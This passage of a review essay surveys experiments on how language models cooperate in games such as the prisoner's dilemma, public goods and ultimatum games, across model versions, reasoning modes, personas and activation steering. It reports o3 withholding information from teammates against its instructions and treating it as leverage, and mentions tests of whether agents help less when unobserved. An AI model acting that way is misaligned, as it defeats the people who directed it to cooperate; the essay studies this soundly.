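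Models can also differ in how they respond to changing partners. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares fixed partners with partners that change between rounds. People cooperated 56% of the time with fixed partners and 29% with changing ones. Phi's cooperation was higher with changing partners, at 50% compared with 28%, and Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions.

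### Changes from one version to the next

Among OpenAI's small models, Affonso reports a steady fall from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. The series includes both "mini" models and the smaller "nano" ones, but the fall remains when only models of the same size class are compared. The figures for Google's models rose over roughly the same period.

| Product line | Cooperation rate by version |
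|---|---|
| OpenAI, mini | 50% (GPT-4o), 39% (GPT-4.1), 6% (GPT-5) |
| OpenAI, nano | 15% (GPT-4.1), 2% (GPT-5) |
| OpenAI, full size | 54% (GPT-4.1), 23% (GPT-5.3), 48% (GPT-5.4) |
| Google, Flash | 8% (Gemini 2.0), 29% (2.5), 57% (3) |
| Google, Pro | 56% (Gemini 3), 36% (3.1) |
| Anthropic, Opus | 70% (Claude 4.5), 72% (4.6) |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | 69% (Claude 4.5), 71% (4.6) |

The trends do not hold across each company's range. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's full-size models fell 31 points and then recovered 25 between two adjacent versions. Google's rise ended with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which cooperated 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro. Only the Claude models held steady, and the comparison covers just one update of each. Because these are finished products, we can't tell from the rates which change in training caused the shifts.

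A customer who replaces an old model with the same company's next one may therefore see a larger change than one who switches companies. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 differ by less than 3 points. Affonso warns that replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would produce an agent that "defects 33 times more frequently". That figure is wrong, because defections would not quite double, from 50% to 94%. The 33 is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate to that of the still smaller GPT-5 Nano. But a drop from cooperating half the time to hardly ever would be a serious problem for anyone who relied on the agent.

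### The last round and the odds of another

Affonso's prompts stated the number of rounds, so a purely self-interested player had no reason to cooperate in the last one. The models handled this very differently.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
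| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 look alike through the first nine rounds, but one of them always defects in the tenth and last. Testing them for only nine rounds would not reveal this difference.

Affonso suggests that Opus values cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may not reason back from the end of the game. Opus's other results fit the simpler explanation well, because it nearly always copies its opponent's last move, and a player who kept copying would also show no drop in cooperation in the last round. De Melo and colleagues found a similar split in a second study, with Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, where last-round play ranged from continued cooperation to systematic defection.

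In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) made the length of each match uncertain. Their prompts told every model to maximize its total score and gave the chance that the match would end after each round. Apart from that chance, the prompts were identical word for word. In the main tournaments, two copies of a Google model and two of an OpenAI model competed alongside 20 agents running classic programmed strategies. After each of five phases, the more successful types grew in number and the less successful ones declined or died out.

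Theory gives a threshold for when cooperation can pay. Suppose a partner cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for ever, and that each round leads to another with probability w. With the usual payoffs, cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − w) on average. Defecting from the start earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good when

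3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, which means w ≥ 1/2.

The tournaments with a 10% or 25% chance of stopping (w = 0.9 and 0.75) are above this threshold, and the one with a 75% chance (w = 0.25) is below it.

| Chance of stopping after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

The models differ by 2 points when the chance of stopping is 10% and by 94 points when it is 75%, so an experimenter who had run only the 10% tournament would have called them equally cooperative. Across these six rates, the model accounts for 31% of the variation, the chance of stopping for 27%, and the interaction between them for 42%.

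Payne and Alloui-Cros describe Gemini as ruthless and strategic, and OpenAI's model as trusting to a fault, but they ran each tournament only once. The models also faced different partners in the 75% tournament, because GPT-4o Mini died out after two phases while Gemini continued in a population increasingly made up of its own copies and of agents that open with a defection.

In a final tournament, Claude 3 Haiku joined GPT-4o Mini and Gemini. All three cooperated between 92% and 96% of the time, but they responded differently to being exploited. After cooperating with an opponent who defected, Claude cooperated again in 63% of cases, GPT-4o Mini in 47% and Gemini in 9%. Payne and Alloui-Cros call such patterns "strategic fingerprints" and find them distinctive for each company's models. But Claude's pattern doesn't seem to hold across Anthropic's models. In Affonso's games, the newer Claude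 models cooperated only 4 to 9% of the time after an opponent defected. Either Anthropic's models changed or the different setting led them to behave differently.

The setting certainly matters, because the two models that took part in both experiments cooperated at very different rates in each. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 29% of the time in Affonso's games and 85% in Payne and Alloui-Cros's 10% tournament. For GPT-4o Mini, the rates were 50% and 88%. The games, opponents, wording and stated goal all differed, so the comparison doesn't show which differences caused the change. GPT-4o Mini was the more cooperative of the two in both experiments, which suggests that models' rankings may vary less between settings than their cooperation rates do.

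### When helping costs nothing

In a social dilemma, a model may cooperate rarely because defecting raises its own payoff. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed that incentive. It placed ten agents, all running on the same model, in a fictional company where each held different pieces of information. An agent earned $10,000 for each task it completed, and each task required four pieces, most of them held by other agents. An agent lost nothing by sending a piece and kept a copy. A public directory listed who held what. The prompt instructed every agent to cooperate and to maximize the whole system's revenue.

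The best policy is to ask for everything one needs, send whatever others ask for and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A program that followed this policy finished 204 tasks in 20 rounds. OpenAI's o3 finished 34, or 17% as many, while the smaller and less capable o3-mini finished 50% as many. Across the eight models, a general measure of capability hardly correlated with performance (r = 0.16), but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

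A team can fail because its members won't share or because they don't ask and submit properly. Yadav and colleagues separated these causes by automating one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system requested every missing piece for the agents, so a model that answered requests should have done well. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, so a model only needed to ask and submit.

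The table gives each team's output as a percentage of the program's. The last two columns show the effect of two remedies when the agents again handle requests and replies themselves.

| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Replies automated | Explicit protocol added | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 69% | 62% |
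| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 63% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 77% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | 37% | 33% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 10% | 7% |

The evidence is convincing that o3 could do the task but withheld information from other agents. It performed almost perfectly when the system answered its requests, but its output fell sharply when it only had to answer other agents' requests. Of its private notes, 39% contained language about withholding information or using it as leverage, and one described a piece as "a great bargaining chip", although the payoffs did not reward bargaining. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was poor at making requests and submitting work.

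It is doubtful that o3-mini was unwilling to share. Its output fell from 50% to 17% when the system made the requests automatically, which should have made the task easier. In the normal game it had answered 95% of requests, and almost none of its notes mentioned withholding. The automated system asked every listed holder for every missing piece in each round, and the number of messages per completed task rose from 4 to 23. As a small model, o3-mini may have lost track of them. Poor performance with automated requests can therefore reflect trouble with a crowded prompt as well as reluctance to share.

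The first remedy spelled out the best policy in three short instructions. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of a task's value. Yadav and colleagues conclude that instructions help models that lack competence and payments help those that lack willingness. This holds for o3, whose output nearly tripled with the bonus, though only to half of the optimum. But GPT-5-mini, which they class as unwilling, gained more from the instructions than from the money. One of the instructions, though, was to send information to agents who ask for it, which addresses unwillingness directly.

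The third remedy limited what agents could see. The original prompt instructed agents to maximize total revenue but also showed them a board of each agent's individual earnings, which may have suggested a contest. Yadav and colleagues hid the board, public system messages, and the agents' own earlier notes. Output rose by 49% for GPT-5-mini and more than doubled for GPT-4.1-mini, though from a very low start. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15%, within the margin of error. Because all three sources of information were hidden at once, the gains can't be attributed to hiding the board alone.

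The model matters more than the prompt here, unlike in the gossip experiment. Across the 16 averages with and without the added protocol, the model accounts for 84% of the variation, the protocol for 8% and the interaction for 7%. But part of the model's effect reflects competence, since GPT-4.1-mini would have finished near the bottom however willing it was to share. The original prompt also asked for cooperation, so the protocol only made that request more specific. Models from the same company again differ widely, with Google's two at 79% and 30% and OpenAI's four between 6% and 50%.

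### Models released since mid-2026

Recent models also raise the question of whether equal amounts of cooperation have the same cause. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in a simulated economy. Each agent earns credits by completing tasks and pays 10 credits a round for computing. If its balance falls below zero, the system shuts it down permanently. The agent chooses between packages of work that pay different amounts to itself and to another model, so it can give up credits to help the other.

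An agent might help another model because it cares about that model, because it expects a favour in return, or because the two share a goal. Perrault and Wilder separate these motives by changing one condition at a time. They propose varying whether the other model will learn of the choice. If helping drops when the choice is secret, the agent was probably counting on a return. Another test rewards the other model with tasks it seems to enjoy instead of credits. These tasks are less useful than credits for other purposes, so an agent that still helps has less to gain. Perrault and Wilder conclude that different models' behaviour arises from substantively different mechanisms. Two models with the same cooperation rate could therefore behave differently once their interests conflict or nobody is watching.

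They also warn that current models' dispositions in this area are not very firm. Changing how the prompt frames the task, or what role it suggests to the agent, can greatly alter behaviour, and they expect any one set of results to be of limited use for predicting how the same models behave elsewhere.

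## Altered versions of a single model

A ranking of finished products can't show why one model cooperates more than another, because the products differ in many ways. Comparing closely related models removes some of these differences, and changing a single model while keeping the game the same removes more. Most such experiments concern reasoning. Researchers have also tested models modified to no longer refuse requests, and edited a model's internal activity during decisions about how much to give.

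### Reasoning models in a game with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, argued that reasoning turns models into free-riders. They adapted a public goods experiment that economists first ran with people. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. In each round, every copy joins one of two groups and decides how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pool, which grows by a factor of 1.6 before the members share it equally. In one group, members can then use a separate allowance of 20 tokens to reward or fine one another. Each token spent buys a reward of one token or a fine of three. The other group has no rewards or fines. The prompt gives the rules and the history but no goal.

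| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Decisions to give 5 or less | Course of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | Rising |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 0% | Rising |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 0% | Rising |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | Rising |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | Unstable |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | Flat |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | Flat |
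| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | Unstable |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | Falling |

The four conventional models at the top contributed more than any of the reasoning models. People in the original experiment averaged 18.3 tokens. The last column gives the four types of trajectory that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues distinguish. The two "unstable" cases had only one run each because of the cost, so their swings may not be typical.

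The two groups of models differ in more than reasoning. All the reasoning models come from OpenAI, while two of the conventional ones come from DeepSeek and Meta. The gap persists among OpenAI's models, but these are separate products, and their training may differ in other ways. The prompt also told every agent to write out its reasoning before naming a contribution, so the conventional models also reasoned briefly.

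Only the o3-mini comparison varies reasoning within one model, and there contributions rose with reasoning effort, the opposite of the main result. However, the high-effort setting had only one run, and its average combines two very different levels of giving. At high effort, agents gave 15 tokens or more in 66% of decisions and 5 or fewer in 30%. They also earned the least of all, 554 tokens over the game, when they would have earned 600 by contributing nothing and never sanctioning. Fines explain the shortfall, since each one costs the group four tokens in total.

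In an appendix, the researchers changed the payoffs for Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini. They tried a lower and a higher multiplier, weaker and costlier fines, and endowments of 10 and 40 tokens. Llama contributed between 86% and 95% of its endowment throughout, and o1-mini between 7% and 50%. Across these six settings and the original, the model accounts for 93% of the variation in contribution rates, the settings for 4%, and the interaction between the two for 3%. But the researchers picked these two models as examples of opposite types, and each altered setting had only one run.

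Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also rewrote the rules as a story about a community project. Llama's contributions hardly changed, while o1-mini's share of free-riding decisions fell from 69% to 46%. They conclude that the framing did not significantly alter the core behaviour, which is fair for the ranking but plays down the drop in o1-mini's free-riding. In the story version, the models also had to give their contribution before their explanation, so the wording was not the only change.

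### The same model with and without reasoning

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) kept the model fixed. GPT-4o played a one-round public goods game in which four players each contribute or keep 100 points and the pool doubles. When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write 15 reasoning steps first, it contributed in 33, and five or six steps produced most of this drop. In one five-step example, GPT-4o compared the consequences of each choice and ended with a step on uncertainty and ensuring self-interest, although the prompt had not told it to put itself first. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its answer and respond again cut cooperation by 58%, but such a request may also suggest that the first answer was wrong.

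When reasoning makes a model cooperate less, the drop can count as an effect of the prompt or of the model, depending on how the experimenter gets the model to reason. An instruction to reason in steps is part of the prompt, while a thinking mode that the developer trained in is part of the model.

Li and Shirado also compared pairs of released models. Contributions fell from 96% for GPT-4o to 20% for o1, and from 100% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2% for its "Thinking" version. They assume that the models in each pair share the same foundations, because the release dates are close. This assumption is unnecessary for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose extended thinking is a setting that users can turn on. With it on, contributions fell only from 99% to 93%.

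Two studies from 2026 provide more same-model comparisons. Affonso's 25 models include two that played with thinking on and off. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested seven open-weight models in four games of up to 500 rounds, with and without an instruction to reason before answering. Their prompt told the agents to aim for long-term rewards and said that each round would very probably lead to another. They also varied how many past rounds the agents could see. The last three rows below are from agents that could see 80. (In the trust game, one player hands over money that grows on the way, and the other decides how much to return.)

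| Model | Game | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Public goods, one round | 96% | 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Public goods, one round | 99% | 93% |
| o3-mini | Public goods with sanctions | 46% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ten cooperation games | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ten cooperation games | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Trust game, long | 100% | 7% |
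| Llama 3.3 70B | Public goods, long | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Public goods, long | 0% | 53% |

Reasoning had no consistent effect across these results. It made almost no difference in Affonso's games, perhaps because the ordinary versions also wrote some visible text before choosing. It ended Llama's cooperation in one long game but left it intact in another. Liu, Li and colleagues emphasize each model's largest drop, such as Llama's 93 points, but their full results are more mixed. With 80 rounds in view, reasoning lowered average earnings in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and game, raised them in 8 and left them unchanged in 6, though several of the changes were tiny.

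Reasoning has a much more consistent effect when the agents see no past rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, all seven models cooperated most or all of the time without reasoning, and their rates fell to between 3% and 82% with it. Once the agents could see a single past round, all seven cooperated almost every time, whether they reasoned or not. This makes sense if reasoning brings a model closer to whatever the incentives favour, which is defection in a game without memory but can be cooperation in a long one.

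De Melo and colleagues found something similar in their second study. The reasoning models' choices depended even more on the opponent's actual play than the older models' choices had, and the opponent's facial expression had no significant effect. In the harmony game, where cooperating is also the best move for the individual, the reasoning models cooperated every time, unlike the older ones. However, these were different models, so they differed in more than reasoning.

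OpenAI's o3 doesn't fit this account, because it reasons at length but can still misinterpret the game it is in. In the office simulation of Yadav and colleagues, agents lost nothing by sharing and there was no market, yet both o3 and GPT-5-mini used the language of trading.

Liu, Li and colleagues think the content of the reasoning matters most. In 18 of their 28 combinations, cooperation fell as the agents saw more history. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see two past rounds and 21% when it could see 80. With more history, the written reasoning often listed old defections and mentioned the long-term future less. When the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented mutual cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested.

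To test the idea, they then gave Mistral 7B extra training on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game and left the prompts unchanged. With 80 rounds in view, the model's contributions rose from 50% to nearly 100%. It also cooperated far more in three games not covered in the training, including a rise from 35% to 100% in the trust game.

The change in training clearly affected cooperation, but forward-looking reasoning is less clearly the cause. The researchers chose the examples for their style, not their final move, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so Mistral may simply have learned to cooperate. The researchers point out that the other games label their moves differently. This rules out copying a label, but Mistral could still have learned a general preference for the cooperative option.

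### Llama with refusals removed

Alignment training also teaches models to refuse some requests. Outside developers publish "abliterated" copies of open-weight models, in which they suppress the internal signal associated with refusing. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares people with nine models, including abliterated copies of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

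The study's 625 agents sit on a grid and play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, four on average. Two cooperators earn 7 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 10. Everyone else earns 0, so the dilemma is milder than the standard one because a player whose neighbour defects loses nothing by cooperating. People cooperated 37% of the time on this grid, and Llama 4, the closest match among the models, cooperated 29% of the time.

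The copies without refusals followed systematically different paths from the originals, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that collective outcomes are sensitive to alignment. If so, a change aimed at one behaviour altered another, seemingly unrelated one. They plot the curves but do not estimate an effect, and the comparison covers only two pairs of models on one type of network. Removing refusals may also damage a model in other ways. The altered 70B model is labelled "IQ4 XS", which usually denotes a compressed copy, so compression could explain part of the difference if the original was not compressed in the same way.

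### What a persona changes inside the model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, studied the internal workings of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct while it played the dictator game. In this game, one player decides how to divide a sum, here $100, with a recipient who has no say. Giving doesn't increase the total, so the game tests generosity but is not a social dilemma. The researchers calculated the average gift from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible amounts.

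With no persona, the model gave 46.4%. It gave 49.1% when told "You are a generous decision maker" and 22.1% when "selfish" replaced "generous". The generous persona increased giving only slightly because the default was already close to an equal split.

The model processes text in 32 layers, and each layer represents what it has read so far as a long list of numbers, h. Zhang and colleagues recorded h at the end of the prompt under each persona and took the difference:

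δ = h(generous) − h(selfish).

This difference mixes many things together. To separate them, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites h as a sum of a few "features" out of a very large stock. Each feature has a fixed direction d and a strength that varies with the text, and many correspond to a recognisable idea. The score of a feature is the extent to which the difference points along its direction:

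score = δ · d.

A large positive score means that the generous prompt moves the model's state along that feature more than the selfish prompt does. A negative score means the opposite.

One pair of prompts could produce high scores by chance, so the researchers repeated the calculation with eight other pairs that changed the sum of money, the wording of the task or the adjectives. They kept only features that ranked among the 1,000 strongest in their layer for all nine pairs, with the same sign each time. From these they took the top 2,048, about one in 4,000 of all features. Most of these were in the middle layers.

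They then checked when these features are active in other tasks. They labelled 327 features "System 1" because these respond relatively more to quick judgments, such as the sentiment of a sentence, and 328 "System 2" because these respond relatively more to multi-step problems. About two thirds of the features related to strategy promoted words of self-interest, such as "zero" and "minimal", and the rest promoted words of fairness, such as "split" and "equal".

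The evidence so far showed only that the features accompany generous or selfish prompts. To test whether they affect giving, Zhang and colleagues kept the generous prompt but replaced the strengths of selected features with the values recorded under the selfish one. Overwriting the System 2 features reduced giving by 10.3 points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the personas. Overwriting the System 1 features reduced it by 1.0 point, and overwriting an equally large random set of the unlabelled features reduced it by 0.6. The reverse swap raised giving under the selfish prompt.

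The last test did without personas. The researchers multiplied each labelled feature's change in strength by its direction and added the results up, layer by layer, into a steering vector f. While the model answered a neutral prompt, they replaced its state h with

h′ = h + αf.

Setting α to 1 adds the full generous-minus-selfish difference, and setting it to −1 subtracts it. Positive values moved gifts towards an equal split, and negative values moved them towards zero. The same vector also worked in games that were not used to find it. In the trust game, the model's average investment was 16.4% without steering, 43.2% with α at 1 and 2.8% with α at −1. Contributions to a public good also rose with positive α and fell with negative α.

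What the vector represents is less clear. In most of these games, the generous answer is also the larger number. The exception is the responder's part in the ultimatum game, where a player names the smallest offer it will accept. Positive steering raised that minimum, although a purely generous player would accept less. The vector may therefore represent fairness, or a tendency to name larger sums when dividing money. Steering barely changed the answers to three arithmetic puzzles, which counts against a general shift towards larger numbers. However, puzzles with one correct answer leave less room for a shift. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the features may capture only part of the process, and they studied a single small model.

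Still, the experiment shows that part of a persona's effect works through features the model learned in training, and that changing those features affects giving even when the prompt mentions no persona. It doesn't show whether the model learned them in pretraining or later. In a model trained differently, the word "selfish" might activate weaker features, or features with less influence on the choice, and the same line would then change giving less. The 27-point gap between the two personas therefore depends on both the prompt and Llama's training, and it can't be divided into a share for each.

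## Personas and goals given to the same model

Several other experiments change only the persona or goal given to the same model. Some find much larger effects in social dilemmas than the generous and selfish personas had on Llama's gifts. In other games, personas change little, and one group of researchers has proposed a rule for when they matter. In all these experiments, the model picks each move itself instead of writing a strategy in advance.

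In an early study, *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2023) had GPT-3.5 play the dictator game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma as characters such as a "selfless philanthropist" or a "ruthless equities trader". In the final journal version (Phelps and Russell, 2025), altruistic and cooperative characters gave and cooperated most, selfish and competitive ones least, and a control fell in between. The data convincingly supported only three of their ten hypotheses, and the results varied somewhat among three releases of GPT-3.5. They also describe an earlier dictator-game experiment by John Horton, in which such personas worked on newer versions of GPT-3 but made no difference on older ones, so sensitivity to a persona depends on the model.

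### Five personality traits in a repeated game

Psychologists often describe personality using five traits, the "Big Five". Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, first measured these traits in three OpenAI models by giving each model a standard 44-item questionnaire 20 times. The scores below run from 1 to 5.

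| Trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

The models then played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against five programmed opponents. One always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. The other two were tit-for-tat and "grim trigger", which cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. Every prompt listed the payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) and told the model to aim for as many points as possible in the long run.

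The three models scored almost the same on agreeableness, but the questionnaire was a poor guide to how they played when the prompt said nothing about personality. GPT-3.5 cooperated fairly often even with the opponent that always defected, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 were more cautious. GPT-5 also tended to defect in the last round against partners that had cooperated throughout.

Sakai and colleagues next told each model its own scores, with a sentence explaining each one. Cooperation stayed the same or rose. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o cooperated more with the defecting and random opponents and earned less as a result. GPT-5 cooperated almost all the time with the three opponents that reward cooperation, about as often as before with the one that always defected, and only slightly more often with the random one. The explanation of the agreeableness score probably accounts for much of the increase, because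 it described all three models as "generally cooperative and trusting".

In the last experiment, the researchers set one trait at a time to 1 or 5 and left the others at their measured values. Agreeableness had the largest effect in GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, by a wide margin in the last two. Extraversion had a weaker effect in GPT-3.5.

| Model | Agreeableness set to 1 | Agreeableness set to 5 |
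|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Less cooperation than with any other trait changed, against every opponent | About as much cooperation as with other traits changed |
| GPT-4o | 0% against every opponent | More cooperation with defecting and random opponents, and the lowest earnings of any personality |
| GPT-5 | 0% against every opponent | More cooperation, but a smaller rise than GPT-4o's with defecting and random opponents |

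The fall to 0% meant a much lower score. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects earns 14 points, 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, while one who always cooperates earns 30. The persona therefore overrode the instruction to earn as many points as possible.

However, the wording of the personas favoured agreeableness. The prompt for an agreeableness score of 1 described the model as "strongly prioritizing self-interest". The prompt for the lowest openness score described a preference for familiar approaches, and none of the sentences for the other four traits mentions anyone's interests. The experiment shows that these models follow an attitude stated in the prompt, but it provides less evidence about whether agreeableness as a psychological trait matters more than the others. The wording also helps to explain why a score of 5 had a smaller effect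 than a score of 1. The models already scored above 4, so the description changed only from "generally" to "highly" cooperative.

### Collective and selfish goals in a public goods game

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) varied the model's goal instead of its personality. The "collective" prompt began with "Prioritize collective welfare", the "selfish" prompt told the model to maximize its own payoff, and the "neutral" prompt gave only the rules. GPT-4o always played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick always played Qwen3 235B. Each pair played 100 games with each of the nine prompt combinations.

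Each game had 20 rounds. Each player received 10 points per round, and the pool's multiplier was 1.6, so a player got back 0.8 of each point it contributed.

Both the goal and the model affected how contributions changed over the rounds. In a reworded version of the experiment, GPT-4o's contributions held steady or rose under the collective and neutral prompts, whatever Sonnet 4 did, but declined under the selfish prompt. In the same version, Llama 4 stopped contributing in the last round under all three prompts. In a third version, four copies of one model played together. Contributions settled at around 8 points out of 10 among Qwen3 copies with the collective prompt, but fell towards zero among Llama 4 copies with the neutral prompt.

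Long and Teplica plot the contributions round by round but don't estimate how much of the variation comes from the prompt and how much from the model. Such an estimate would be hard to interpret because of how the models were paired. GPT-4o never played with Llama 4's partner, and players respond to what their partners give, so a gap between GPT-4o's and Llama 4's contributions could partly reflect the difference between their partners, Sonnet 4 and Qwen3.

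The researchers were mainly interested in another line of the prompt, which described the model's partner as "another AI agent" in half the games and as the model itself, by name, in the other half. The second description was false in the two-player games. The table shows how many more points each model contributed per round when the prompt named it as its own partner. Each figure averages the published differences over the three goals the partner could have.

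| Model | Collective, original | Neutral, original | Selfish, original | Collective, reworded | Neutral, reworded | Selfish, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | +0.9 | +2.1 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +3.4 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.7 | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | −0.3 | +3.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

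In the original version, three of the four models gave much more under the selfish prompt when told they were playing themselves. Long and Teplica suspect this is because a model expects an opponent with the same abilities to reason as it does. A missing instruction may be a simpler explanation. The paper prints the prompt for this condition twice, and the full text in the appendix lacks the instruction to maximize one's own payoff. If the models read the appendix version, they had no selfish goal in this condition, which would mostly explain the rise of 2 to 3 points.

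The reworded prompts do include the instruction in both conditions, and the rise disappeared when they were used. But the researchers also stopped asking for reasons before each contribution and stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name in every round. Sonnet 4's outputs had sometimes treated that repetition as meaningful, and in one game they included a comment on "the SEVENTH reminder" and its competitive emphasis.

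When four copies of Sonnet 4 actually played one another with the collective prompt, they contributed up to 2.5 points more if told they were playing themselves. In the two-player games, the same line had mostly lowered their contributions. So naming the opponent can raise or lower contributions, depending on the rest of the prompt and the number of players.

### Offers and replies in the ultimatum game

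Personas had a large effect on one side of the ultimatum game and almost none, on average, on the other. In this game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) tested 17 fairly small open-weight models in both roles. The proposer could split €40 equally or keep €32 and offer €8. The responder always faced the €8 offer.

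The personas represented five levels of the "Dark Factor", a measure of how far people pursue their own interests at others' expense. The level 1 prompt described the model as putting "fairness and cooperation over personal gain", while the level 5 prompt said it "ruthlessly" pursued its own interests and might even enjoy others' suffering.

| Level of selfishness | Proposers who offer an equal split | Responders who accept €8 |
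|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 69% |
| 2 | 77% | 78% |
| 3 | 42% | 92% |
| 4 | 18% | 86% |
| 5 | 17% | 75% |

(The 78% and the 18% are calculated from other averages in the paper.) Fair offers fell by 74 points, compared with a 56-point difference between people with low and high scores on the same trait. Acceptance first rose and then fell, ending only 6 points above where it began. By contrast, human responders with high scores rejected the unfair offer far more often than those with low scores.

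Ferraz and colleagues also divided up the variation for each role.

| Role | Persona | Model | Interaction | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 37% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| Responder | 4% | 42% | 26% | 28% |

With the same models, personas and game, the persona accounts for more of the differences in behavior than the model does among proposers, but less than a tenth as much as the model among responders. Two experimenters who each tested a different role would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about which matters more.

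The persona effect among responders is small partly because of averaging. Five models accepted every offer at every level, so the persona had no effect on their decisions. In the others, the correlation between selfishness and acceptance averaged close to zero but varied widely. Qwen 2.5 became much more likely to reject the offer as its persona became more selfish (a correlation of −0.69), while other models became more likely to accept. These opposite effects cancel out in the average but show up in the interaction between model and persona, whose share is over six times that of persona alone.

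After each decision, the models had to write a short justification, and in both roles the wording changed steadily with the persona. Across the five levels, the share of justifications containing "fairness" fell from 89% to 9%, and the share containing "gain" rose from 30% to 73%. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that responders took in the persona and reasoned accordingly, but that their training kept their choices from changing. This infers a lot from the justifications, which the models wrote after deciding and which therefore aren't a record of how they decided. "Fairness" and "cooperation" also appear in the level 1 persona itself, so a model that only repeated its instructions would produce some of the same change.

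Larger commercial models reacted more extremely. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 made only fair offers at levels 1 and 2 and only unfair ones from level 3 upwards. As a responder, GPT-5.1 accepted every time.

### Backstories in split or steal

Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, gave their agents more lifelike personas. Each of the 20 characters had a name, an age and a short history. One was a Lisbon car salesman who is pleasant but always thinks of his own financial gain; another was a law student who no longer trusts people after a colleague stole credit for her work. Four small open-weight models played every character in European Portuguese against GPT-4.1 Mini, which had no persona. In each of 15 rounds, the two players exchanged remarks and then chose to split (cooperate) or steal (defect), with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

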